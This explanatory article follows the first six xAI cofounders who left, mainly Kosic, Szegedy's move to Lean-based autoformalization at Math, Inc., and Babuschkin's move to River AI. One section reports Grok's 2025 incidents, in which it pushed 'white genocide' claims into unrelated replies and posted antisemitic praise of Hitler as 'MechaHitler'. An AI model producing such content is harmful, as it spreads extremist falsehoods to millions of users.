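# The first six cofounders to leave xAI, and where they went

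## xAI and its twelve founders

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023 with eleven other people. Six of the eleven had left by February 2026. Kyle Kosic went first, in June 2024, back to his former employer OpenAI. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025 and turned to machine-checked mathematics, in which a computer verifies a proof line by line. Igor Babuschkin followed in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and Greg Yang in January 2026 because of illness, staying on as an informal adviser. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within about a day of each other in February 2026, and neither named a new employer at the time.

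### The company, Grok and Colossus

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Musk announced the company on July 12, and xAI (2023) gave its goal that day as understanding "the true nature of the universe". *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) describes the goal as building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

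Musk founded xAI largely because of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He had helped create OpenAI but left its board in 2018 and often attacked it afterwards, especially once it had set up a for-profit arm. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by the time xAI launched, and Musk told people that Microsoft effectively controlled it. Two days after the launch, he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He also offered a loftier motive in an April 2023 interview quoted by Engadget, in which he wished for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would do more good than harm.

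The timing drew some criticism because in March 2023, the month of the Nevada filing, Musk had joined researchers and executives in calling for a pause in the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn cofounder and former OpenAI board member, said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed such a call while speeding up his own effort. xAI did take on Dan Hendrycks as a safety adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of existential danger from AI.

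Grok is the name of both xAI's language models and the chatbot that runs on them. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the chatbot uses those predictions to produce answers. xAI released the first Grok in early November 2023, less than four months after the company's launch, and built it into X, formerly Twitter, which Musk already owned. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Kosic left before Grok-2 came out, Szegedy left in the same month that Grok-3 was released, and Babuschkin left the month after Grok 4 was released.

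Colossus is the supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, on which xAI trains Grok. Training a language model means doing a vast number of simple calculations side by side, which chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. Colossus came online in September 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026), and eWeek's *Elon Musk's xAI Raises $20B in New Funding* puts its size at launch at 100,000 GPUs. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while xAI claimed over one million "H100 GPU equivalents" for the end of 2025. xAI's figure measures computing power, so one newer processor can count as several H100s, and it also includes a second installation, Colossus II.

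Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. After two name changes, xAI is now called the SpaceX Super Intelligence group, the name used in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. All six people in this account worked there when it was called xAI.

### The founding team

On launch day, xAI listed twelve names on its website. Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk forms xAI, his answer to OpenAI* (2023) reproduced the list, and the table keeps xAI's order. The previous employers come mainly from Beltran and from Metz and McBride. The responsibilities come mostly from later news reports, so several describe a founder's last job at xAI rather than their first.

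| Founder | Previous employer | Main responsibility at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX (still chief executive of both) | Chief executive |
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI and DeepMind | Chief engineer |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | Pretraining; Grok Code |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Reasoning and foundation models |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI researcher |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Research and safety |
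| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Helped lead Macrohard |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's de facto chief of staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Image generation |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Member of technical staff |

Seven of the twelve had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, and Ba had been an intern there. The team had long publication records, which xAI advertised with a list of methods and systems its members had helped create. Ba, who came on leave from an assistant professorship, had coauthored the 2014 paper on Adam with Diederik Kingma. Adam is a procedure for training neural networks that gives each of the network's adjustable numbers its own step size. The paper had more than 95,000 citations by the time xAI launched, the most of any in AI.

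Some of the other items on xAI's list are easy to match to people. Szegedy coauthored the paper on batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range so that it learns faster. Yang worked on μTransfer, a way to find good training settings on a small model and apply them to a large one, which saves a lot of money when a single run of the large model occupies a data center. Wu and Szegedy had already worked together at Google on autoformalization, which uses AI to translate ordinary written mathematics into a language that a computer can check.

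### Eleven or twelve

Counts of the founders differ by one, depending on whether they include Musk. Metz and McBride wrote of 12 men, "including Musk", because the website listed 12 names. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) and The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) use the same count. By this count, the six who left were half the team, which is why headlines in February 2026 used the word "half".

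The Next Web and Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* count only the founders who joined Musk. Fortune (2026) says explicitly that "the original 11 cofounders" do not include him. On this count, the first six to leave were more than half of the founders, about 55 percent. The other five left by the end of March 2026, which left none of the eleven, or one of twelve if Musk is counted.

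Nolan includes Kosic's exit among five "within the past year", but the same article dates it to mid-2024, about twenty months before the article was published. Five is still roughly right if Szegedy, who left in February 2025, is counted instead of Kosic.

### Who was responsible for what

The early company had few formal titles. Four months after the launch, Beltran listed Babuschkin, Nordeen, Zhang and Dai as technical staff, and Kosic simply as a cofounder. More exact descriptions mostly come from articles about people leaving. 1001rss' *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a copy of a Business Insider report, says that Pohlen helped lead Macrohard, xAI's project to have AI agents do the work of a software company. But Musk only announced Macrohard in August 2025, so this can't be what Pohlen did for the first two years. Similarly, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild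 xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) says that Zhang oversaw the image generation product, but Grok had no image generation until Grok-2.

With that caution, the division of labor looks roughly like this. Kosic was responsible for infrastructure, meaning the machines and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together through a long training run. Babuschkin was chief engineer. Kroiss led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from raw text. Wu led reasoning, the later stage that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Ba led research and safety.

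According to The Decoder, Wu was responsible for foundation models as well as reasoning. Pretraining produces foundation models, so his job overlapped with Kroiss's. Kroiss may have worked under Wu, or they may have been responsible for this work at different times. Kroiss also led Grok Code, the company's coding product, according to 1001rss.

xAI therefore lost different things in the six departures. Kosic left about three months before Colossus came online, so xAI started using its most important machine without the founder who had overseen infrastructure. It lost its chief engineer when Babuschkin left. Szegedy and Yang were valuable for what they knew. Beltran's chart lists one as an AI researcher and the other as a mathematician, and shows no team under either. Their departures probably disrupted daily operations less, though a loss of research judgment is hard to see from outside.

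Wu's departure affected xAI's management the most, at least as the company was organized in late 2025. In a November 2025 organization chart, The Information named Wu and Zhang as two of the most important figures at xAI and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. When Ba left, xAI lost the founder whose job description included safety.

At least two founders reported directly to Musk: Wu, according to The Decoder, and Nordeen, according to Asia Business Daily. Nordeen had managed technical programs for Tesla's self-driving team, and The Information calls him Musk's de facto chief of staff. Other reporting lines are uncertain because Musk's direct reports changed often. A companion article from The Information says Musk paid closer attention to xAI in the second half of 2025, which led to frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings.

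### Growth to the end of 2025

xAI was much larger when Wu and Ba left than when Kosic did. It started with the twelve founders and had more than 1,200 employees in 2025. In September of that year it laid off 500 people from its largest division at once, all of them data annotators, who label and correct the material that Grok learns from.

In May 2024, shortly before Kosic's exit, xAI raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion, including the new money (Malay Mail, 2024). It raised another $6 billion that December at a valuation above $40 billion, according to Beltran (2025) in *The top power players at Elon Musk’s OpenAI competitor, xAI*. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the owner of X, in exchange for shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, and ended the 2023 arrangement that had kept the two companies separate. The Information found that their staffs still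 worked largely apart late in the year.

In January 2026, xAI announced that it had closed its next big round, raising $20 billion. SiliconANGLE cites a CNBC report from the previous November that the round would value the company at $230 billion. The Next Web gives about the same figure, while eWeek has it lower, at "approaching $200 billion". If $230 billion is right, xAI's valuation had risen nearly tenfold in about twenty months, during which Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin all left.

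xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Much of that revenue presumably came from X, since The Decoder wrote in February 2026 that xAI earned almost nothing on its own. xAI also combined X's users with Grok's when it claimed to reach about 600 million people a month, so that figure is a poor measure of how many people used Grok, the founders' own product.

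## Kosic returns to OpenAI and Szegedy turns to machine-checked mathematics, 2024 to early 2025

Kyle Kosic had been back at OpenAI for over a month when the public learned that he had left xAI. He continued to build the systems that train large AI models, first at OpenAI and later at a startup led by Jeff Bezos. Christian Szegedy, the second founder to leave, moved into the much narrower field of machine-checked mathematics.

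### Kyle Kosic

Kosic is an engineer who keeps very large computer systems running. He joined OpenAI in 2021, according to Jeanfrancois's *xAI Co-Founder Joins Secret Jeff Bezos Project* (2026). His best-documented work there was on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him among 18 core contributors to pretraining, as "Uptime and stability lead".

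In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so one dead chip or loose cable can stop all of them. Engineers save the model's state at intervals, replace the broken part and resume from the last save. A chip that keeps running but computes wrong numbers is worse, because nothing stops and the errors spread into the model. Kosic's other GPT-4 credits cover both problems. They include distributed training infrastructure, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting", which means watching a run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Igor Babuschkin worked on GPT-4's optimization and architecture.

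Kosic joined xAI in May 2023, two months before its public launch, and did similar work there. In a slide deck for prospective investors, xAI described him as a founding member and a "full-stack reliability engineer and data scientist" who worked on automation, scalability and distributed computing. Fortune made the deck public in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024), the article that also broke the news of his exit.

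That article appeared on June 28, 2024. Kosic's LinkedIn profile said he had left xAI in April, and he rejoined OpenAI in May as a member of its technical staff. Some later accounts say he left in June, but April is the better date because it comes from Kosic himself. He had therefore spent about eleven months at xAI, which had roughly 100 employees when the news came out.

The earlier date means Kosic left about a month before xAI announced its $6 billion funding round, not after it. xAI's fundraising deck had featured him prominently, but it isn't clear whether any investor saw it after he left.

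Kosic's exit date also matters for the credit he gets for Colossus. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI* credited him with leading the infrastructure behind it, and Sherwood News' *Bezos poaches xAI cofounder from OpenAI for his Project Prometheus startup* said he worked on the data center. He may well have helped plan Colossus, but it came online in September 2024, about five months after the exit date on his profile, and other people got it running.

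No reason for his exit is on record. OpenAI confirmed to Mathews that he had rejoined but declined to say more, and neither xAI nor Kosic replied. Musk, his boss at xAI, was suing OpenAI that spring over an alleged breach of its founding agreement, and withdrew the suit in June. There is no evidence to show whether Kosic's return was a judgment on xAI or a wish to work with a team he knew and with bigger machines.

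His second period at OpenAI left few public traces. His name is missing from OpenAI's credits for o1, its first reasoning model, and from the contributor list in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad et al., 2025), which describes two models that anyone can download. He may still have contributed to any of these models. The o1 credits, unlike those for GPT-4, have no section for training infrastructure, and they end with thanks to all employees not listed.

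Kosic is no longer at OpenAI. National Technology News' *Bezos's AI start-up poaches xAI co-founder from OpenAI* cites his LinkedIn profile for a departure in "November of 2026". That date is impossible because other outlets carried the story in April 2026, so he must have left in November 2025, after about eighteen months. According to the profile, he had since been a "builder" at a stealth startup, a company that keeps its work secret.

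In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kosic had joined Project Prometheus, which Bezos runs with the former Google executive Vikram Bajaj. Prometheus is developing AI for the physical world, for example to help design engines. Kosic again works on infrastructure. The stealth startup may have been Prometheus. If so, Bezos did hire him from OpenAI, as the headlines said, but five months before they appeared. The Decoder writes that Prometheus had hired hundreds of people in San Francisco, London and Zurich, and that its two leaders wanted to raise tens of billions of dollars for a permanent investment vehicle. The April 2026 reports are the most recent news of Kosic.

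### Szegedy before and at xAI

Szegedy came to AI from mathematics. According to *Christian Szegedy*, a profile on the TWIML podcast's website, he has a PhD in the subject and first worked on chip design, developing mathematical methods for placing components so that signals arrive on time. He then spent more than 12 years at Google.

Four pieces of his research there are widely known. The Inception network recognizes images by processing each part of a picture at several scales in parallel. He and Sergey Ioffe developed batch normalization, which speeds up a network's learning. With six collaborators, he showed that networks have adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. In 2016 he coauthored DeepMath, which used neural networks to select the known facts that a theorem-proving program would need for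 a new proof. He later worked with Tony Wu on autoformalization.

Engineers widely adopted batch normalization, and the original paper explained why it works. But Szegedy no longer believes that explanation, according to the notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), a podcast interview with him. Many deep learning methods work reliably for reasons nobody has established. A mathematical proof shows why a result is true, which may be part of the appeal of mathematics to Szegedy.

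At xAI, Szegedy led the work on code reasoning for Grok 3, which meant getting the model to work through programming problems. Jesse Han of Morph Labs, his next employer, credited him with this in a conference talk, *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025).

### When and why Szegedy left

Most accounts, including Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), date Szegedy's exit to February 2025, but some give 2024. His online profiles don't help much to settle the date. The heading of his TWIML profile lists him as Morph's chief scientist, but the text below still describes him as a cofounder "at xAI".

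Other evidence favors 2025. In late June 2024, Mathews found that everyone on the original team except Kosic still appeared to be at xAI, which rules out the first half of that year. Szegedy's credit for Grok 3 also fits a later exit, because xAI released that model in mid-February 2025, the week before Fortune (2025) reported on a dispute over its instructions. He could have done this work and left in late 2024, before the release, but the only evidence for that is the bare year. February 2025 is therefore very probably right, though the exact day is unknown without a dated post from Szegedy.

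Szegedy's reasons come from interviews he gave much later. In the May 2026 conversation with The Information Bottleneck, he discussed why he had left xAI to work on formal mathematics. *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025), from the podcast The Flip Side, pairs his exit with the idea of "verified superintelligence", a very capable AI whose output a computer can check. The notes for both episodes describe what drew him to the new work and mention no quarrel with Musk. That explanation matches what he had been doing since 2016, so it is plausible even though people tend to tidy up their reasons for leaving a job once they have their own company to promote.

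Han announced at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025 that Szegedy was joining Morph Labs as chief scientist. Morph's main product was a cloud service that copies a whole running computer in a fraction of a second. An AI agent can then try several actions from the same starting point, keep the copy that went well and discard the others. This is useful only if something decides which copy went well, and Han called that part the verifier.

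Han's demonstrations used simple verifiers. In one, a restricted chess program rated positions, and another checked only that a server had started. The plan for Szegedy was far more ambitious. Han wanted a model that would use formal verification software to check its own reasoning and express its results in a machine-checkable language. He promised a first version, Magi One, for early 2026.

### How formalization works

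Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. The most widely used language for this is Lean, and the program that checks the proofs is also called Lean. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, can illustrate the procedure.

On paper, the proof takes one line. If m = 2a and n = 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, then m + n = 2a + 2b, which is 2(a + b).

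The first job is to replace the word "even" with something exact. A whole number is even if there is another whole number that gives it when doubled. With that definition written out, the theorem and its proof can look like this in Lean:

```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
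  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first four lines are the statement. "Int" means the whole numbers, including negative ones, and ∃ means "there exists". The labels hm and hn name the two assumptions, that m is even and that n is even. The fourth line has the conclusion that some whole number c exists such that m + n is twice c.

The other three lines are the proof. The "obtain" lines take the numbers a and b that the assumptions guarantee and name the facts m = 2a and n = 2b. The last line sets c to a + b. It then replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, and multiplies out 2(a + b) using Int.mul_add, the library's distributive rule. This makes both sides of the equation the same string of symbols, which completes the proof.

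The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the assumptions, the basic axioms or a theorem that has already passed the same check. If the last line were a + b + 1 instead of a + b, the two sides would no longer match and Lean would report an error. Nobody needs to trust the writer, because the kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

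However, Lean can't check that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. If a careless translator had ended the fourth line with "m + n = c" instead of "m + n = 2 * c", the theorem would claim only that the sum of two whole numbers equals some whole number. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial claim under the name even_plus_even. Topos Institute (2026) lists this problem first in slides on the challenges of formalizing mathematics at scale: "Is the formalization the same?" A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but that is much less work than reading the proof, which for a serious theorem can run to tens of thousands of lines.

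All this is slow to do by hand. The Topos Institute slides describe the formalization of a proof by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao as an amazing advance in collaboration, but they describe the effort of doing the same for the rest of mathematics as prohibitive. Autoformalization, the use of AI to do the translating, is meant to reduce that effort.

### Why this suited Szegedy

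Language models usually reason in ordinary prose, where a wrong step can look as convincing as a right one. Having a second model check the prose helps only somewhat. Nature reports that language models still miss many errors in mathematical text and flag some that don't exist, and that researchers consider translation into Lean the safer strategy. Lean rejects failed proofs, so a model can make many failed attempts without giving readers a reason to doubt the one that passes.

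In a September 2025 interview, TWIML's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy contrasted the informal reasoning of current models, which is prone to errors and subversion, with formal reasoning, which is provably correct. The word "subversion" recalls his work on adversarial examples, which helped show that someone who knows how a network works can fool it with an image that looks normal. A proof checker is much harder to fool this way because its result doesn't depend on how convincing a proof looks.

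He also argued, more practically, that reinforcement learning, which improves models by rewarding good answers, works best when the rewards are accurate. People and other models make mistakes when they grade proofs, while Lean grades them automatically and reliably. Every proof that passes can also serve as training data. Szegedy thinks such data could help train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields.

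Szegedy also wants to use machine-checked proofs outside mathematics. He told The Information Bottleneck that he wants software that comes with proofs, in place of AI-written apps that break when someone reorganizes the code, and he hopes for similar guarantees in chemistry and parts of biology. Software is a reasonable next step because programmers can often say exactly what a program should do, but much of what people want from AI has no such description. A chapter of the interview with The Flip Side covers the limits of formalizing a concept like "cat detection". Szegedy's Inception network could recognize cats, but no one can define a picture of a cat in Lean. Honesty and harmlessness in an AI system are at least as hard to define, so a proof checker covers only part of what people mean by trustworthy AI.

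### Math, Inc. and Gauss

Szegedy next moved to Math, Inc., a California startup that builds an autoformalization agent called Gauss. Gauss is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, writing Lean, reading the error messages and trying again. The Flip Side calls Szegedy the company's founder and says he spun it out of Morph Labs, though in December 2025 The Flip Side also still listed him as Morph's chief scientist. He probably began the move around September 2025. TWIML introduced him as Morph's chief scientist on September 2, and Math, Inc. announced its first big result nine days later.

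This was a formalization of the strong prime number theorem. Under the ordinary prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large number x is about x divided by the natural logarithm of x. For one million, the formula gives about 72,400, and the true count is 78,498. The strong version uses a more accurate formula and puts a limit on its error as x grows. Jeremy Avigad and colleagues had formalized the ordinary theorem in the 2000s, but the strong one relies much more on complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers.

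The result was about 25,000 lines of Lean, with some 1,100 theorems and definitions. According to Math, Inc.'s project page, Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs, while people supplied "targeted human scaffolding" and reviewed key lemmas and strategies. Math, Inc. says the work took "just a few weeks" and would otherwise have taken many months or years. The Information Bottleneck says it took two weeks, and that human experts had expected to need another year.

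Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. opened a discussion of the result on the Lean community's forum, archived as *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025). The first reply called the work very impressive. In the next, Matthew Ballard wrote, "Those are some monster proof bodies," meaning that some of the proofs Gauss had written were extremely long. Lean can check such proofs, but people who want to reuse or maintain a proof prefer it in short, clear pieces.

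The second big project was sphere packing, the question of how much of a space identical balls can fill without overlapping. The Ukrainian mathematician Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions, where the best arrangement fills about 25 percent of the space, and then with colleagues for 24 dimensions. She won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for this work. A group of mathematicians was already formalizing the eight-dimensional proof and estimated that it would take another six months with existing tools, but Gauss finished it first.

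The 24-dimensional case then took Gauss two weeks, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026), and the whole formalization grew from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines. Poiroux told Scientific American that this time the company had given Gauss "the paper, nothing else", and that Gauss had produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. Gauss could also search the literature for anything the paper assumed. This was still a large step from the prime number theorem five months earlier, when people had supplied part of the plan. The code has since passed verification.

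| Formalization | Date | Lines of Lean | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem of de Bruijn | June 2025 | 3,500 | Not given |
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 | "A few weeks" |
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | February 2026 | About 200,000 | Two weeks for the 24-dimensional case |

The table follows the list that the company itself uses to show growth in scale. The first entry predates the announcement of Gauss, so it probably dates from Szegedy's time at Morph. Line counts are a crude measure, because a clumsy proof is longer than an elegant one. The reduced need for human guidance is better evidence of progress.

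Not everyone on the human team was happy to see Gauss finish what they had started. "AI is disruptive," one of them, Sidharth Hariharan, told Scientific American with some resignation. Poiroux conceded that the company hadn't fully thought through the consequences, and that it might have looked as if it had kept its progress secret on purpose. Math, Inc. now works with Hariharan and other experts to cover more of mathematics. Poiroux said many areas can't be covered yet because Lean's library lacks the basic definitions and theorems that proofs there would build on. Szegedy has talked about making that library 100 to 1,000 times larger.

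Szegedy was still at Math, Inc. at the time of the May 2026 interview, the latest account of what he is doing. In it, he discussed his bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. Asked whether humanity will handle AI well, he said he distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI.

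## Babuschkin leaves to fund AI safety, then founds River AI, August 2025 to 2026

On August 13, 2025, the day he left xAI, Igor Babuschkin wrote on X that he was leaving to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Kosic's reasons for leaving are not on record, and Szegedy gave his in interviews long afterwards. A year after leaving, Babuschkin was running River AI, a startup with $1.1 billion in funding that helps companies customize AI models, and there was almost no public record of the investment firm.

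### From physics to xAI

Babuschkin began in physics and changed fields around 2016, when DeepMind was getting remarkable results with AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. He gave this account in *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview on the website of General Catalyst, River AI's lead investor. The firm's chief executive, Hemant Taneja, asked friendly questions.

At DeepMind, Babuschkin worked on WaveNet, which turns text into speech, and then on reinforcement learning. He was a technical lead on AlphaStar, according to The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map and make thousands of small decisions before learning whether they worked. It reached grandmaster level, according to The American Bazaar. He also helped develop AlphaCode, which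 wrote many candidate programs for a contest problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium* (2026) calls it the first coding AI to perform competitively in a programming contest.

Babuschkin then joined OpenAI because he liked its belief in scaling, the idea that models keep improving as developers add data and computing power. General Catalyst's introduction dates his time there to the era of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But in his own answer, he says those models persuaded him that OpenAI was onto something, and his best-documented credit is for the later GPT-4.

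When Babuschkin met Musk, Babuschkin wanted AI to have another strong competitor with a different philosophy. He also thought that language models would get much better at reasoning, and Musk was interested in whether they could help him build a better rocket engine. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that his bet on reasoning had proved right. It had, although OpenAI released its first reasoning model before xAI released Grok 3.

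Babuschkin's job at xAI grew with the company. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm*, he first wrote many of the basic tools for starting and managing training runs. He later oversaw engineering for infrastructure, products and applied AI.

### Colossus in 122 days

Babuschkin stressed the construction of Colossus more than any other achievement. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk announced on September 2, 2024, that the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Babuschkin's farewell post gives 120 days, a timeline he recalled industry veterans calling impossible.

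A start 122 days before that weekend would fall in the first days of May 2024, just after Kosic left. But Fortune reported that xAI had selected its Memphis site only in June. Musk may have been counting from an earlier decision or order, or June may only have been when the choice became public.

xAI was fast partly because it used an existing building. Musk had heard that a data center would take 18 to 24 months, so he looked for a vacant building and found a former Electrolux factory, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. The popular comparison of 122 days with two years is therefore between converting a factory and building a data center.

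Training on Colossus still began very quickly, 19 days after the first rack of computers reached the data center floor, according to TechPowerUp. The machines also had to work together. Colossus connects them through remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory without going through the other's operating system. This saves time because the computers constantly exchange results during training. Babuschkin recalled that Musk once flew to the data center with the team and stayed all night until they had fixed a set of problems, according to Entrepreneur.

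TechPowerUp credits xAI and Nvidia jointly with building Colossus, and Dell and Supermicro were also partners, so Babuschkin's account describes one team's part in a large industrial project. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) judged that Colossus was still the largest fully operational single cluster in September 2025, a month after he left. It had roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and another 30,000 of a newer type. They added that its power draw of about 300 megawatts was modest compared with the gigawatt sites that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were building.

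### The farewell post

Babuschkin's August 13 post was warm throughout. He recalled that when he first met Musk, they talked for hours about AI and the future. He wrote that Musk had warned for years about the dangers of powerful AI, and that the two shared a vision of using it to benefit humanity. He also mentioned his parents, who had emigrated from Russia, and called building AI that advances humanity his lifelong dream.

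Babuschkin's turn toward safety came at a dinner with Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Tegmark was among the leading researchers behind the March 2023 call for a pause in AI training, which Musk also joined. Tegmark showed Babuschkin a photo of his two young sons and asked how to build AI safely so that children like them could flourish. According to The Decoder, the conversation affected Babuschkin deeply.

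Babuschkin wrote that Musk taught him to be fearless about digging into technical problems personally and to have a "maniacal" sense of urgency. He also wrote that xAI "executes at ludicrous speed" and had shipped its most advanced models faster than any company in history.

Musk publicly replied to thank Babuschkin, adding, "We wouldn't be here without you," according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025).

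In the post, Babuschkin explains why he cared about safety more clearly than why he had to leave xAI to work on it. By his own account, xAI had started from a concern about dangerous AI, and he ran most of its engineering, so few people were better placed to make Grok safer. His praise for speed also fits a little awkwardly with his new purpose, because safety researchers were criticizing xAI at the time for releasing models without the safety testing reports that other companies publish.

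### Grok's posts and the other exits that summer

Grok caused two scandals in the three months before Babuschkin left. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

The July incident was worse. Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a software update that, for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. In both cases, xAI blamed the instructions and software around the model, which an engineer can change in minutes, rather than what the model had learned over months of training. Such faults are easier to repair, but they also mean that a single careless or deliberate edit could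 change what Grok told millions of people.

In the weeks before Babuschkin's exit, Grok also drew criticism for a feature that let users make nude videos of public figures. A larger scandal over sexualized images came in January 2026, after he had left.

Other senior people were also leaving. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X in July and, SiliconANGLE notes, didn't mention the scandals when she left. Robert Keele, xAI's head of legal affairs, left in early August. The finance chief had also quit after only months in the role, according to a September 8 headline in Storyboard18's *Inside xAI* (2025).

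Neither did Babuschkin. The Decoder acknowledges this but infers from the timing that "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role". That is a guess with no source inside xAI to support it, but it isn't unreasonable. He announced a new interest in safety about five weeks after his company's chatbot had praised Hitler, and he oversaw product engineering, so he almost certainly knew about the incident. People who leave a company on good terms, perhaps with valuable shares in it, also have reason not to criticize it in public.

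But the timing fits other explanations equally well. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and engineers often wait until a major release is finished before leaving. The dinner with Tegmark may also have mattered as much as Babuschkin said it did. Without a statement from him or someone who worked with him, the Grok scandals can only be treated as background to his exit, not as an established cause.

Babuschkin gave a different account in August 2026, when Taneja asked how he had come to found River. He didn't mention Tegmark or the dinner. He said he had realized during his work on Grok that AI would change the world while a few big companies owned and controlled it, and he wondered what would happen to everyone else. xAI was one of those companies, so this comes closer to criticizing his old employer than anything in the farewell post, though he didn't put it that way. The two accounts are compatible,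 since a person can worry about both safety and control, but he gave the second while promoting River, whose product is control.

### Babuschkin Ventures

When Babuschkin left, he announced Babuschkin Ventures, a firm that would support AI safety research and invest in startups building AI and agents that "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe".

These call for different kinds of money. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and hopes that a few become very valuable. Much safety research produces nothing to sell. A new way of detecting deception in a model, for example, is most useful if every developer can have it for free, so researchers doing this kind of work usually need grants. Babuschkin didn't say in his announcement how large the fund was, or whether the firm would make grants, invest in safety companies that could earn a return, or do both.

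As of December 2026, the firm has no publicly known grants or portfolio companies. Private investors don't have to publish their holdings, so Babuschkin may well have backed people quietly. But safety researchers tend to name their funders, so a large grant program would probably have left some record by now. The only sizable investment journalists have linked to him since he left xAI is in his own company.

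The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own* says Babuschkin left xAI "initially to set up a venture firm", which suggests he had moved on from the firm, but nobody has reported that it closed.

### River AI's launch and its $1.1 billion

River AI incorporated in Nevada on April 20, 2026. Let's Data Science's *Igor Babuschkin Seeks Up to $1B for River AI* attributes the date to documents that Forbes reviewed. In a blog post that summer, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Babuschkin described the personal AI he wanted to build as "yours, not rented".

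Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) had already described the company's fundraising on May 14, citing several unnamed people familiar with the deal. They said River wanted up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion, General Catalyst might lead the investment, and Babuschkin was putting in up to $100 million of his own money. Forbes didn't yet know what the company would make, but counted it among the "neolabs", a wave of new AI research startups.

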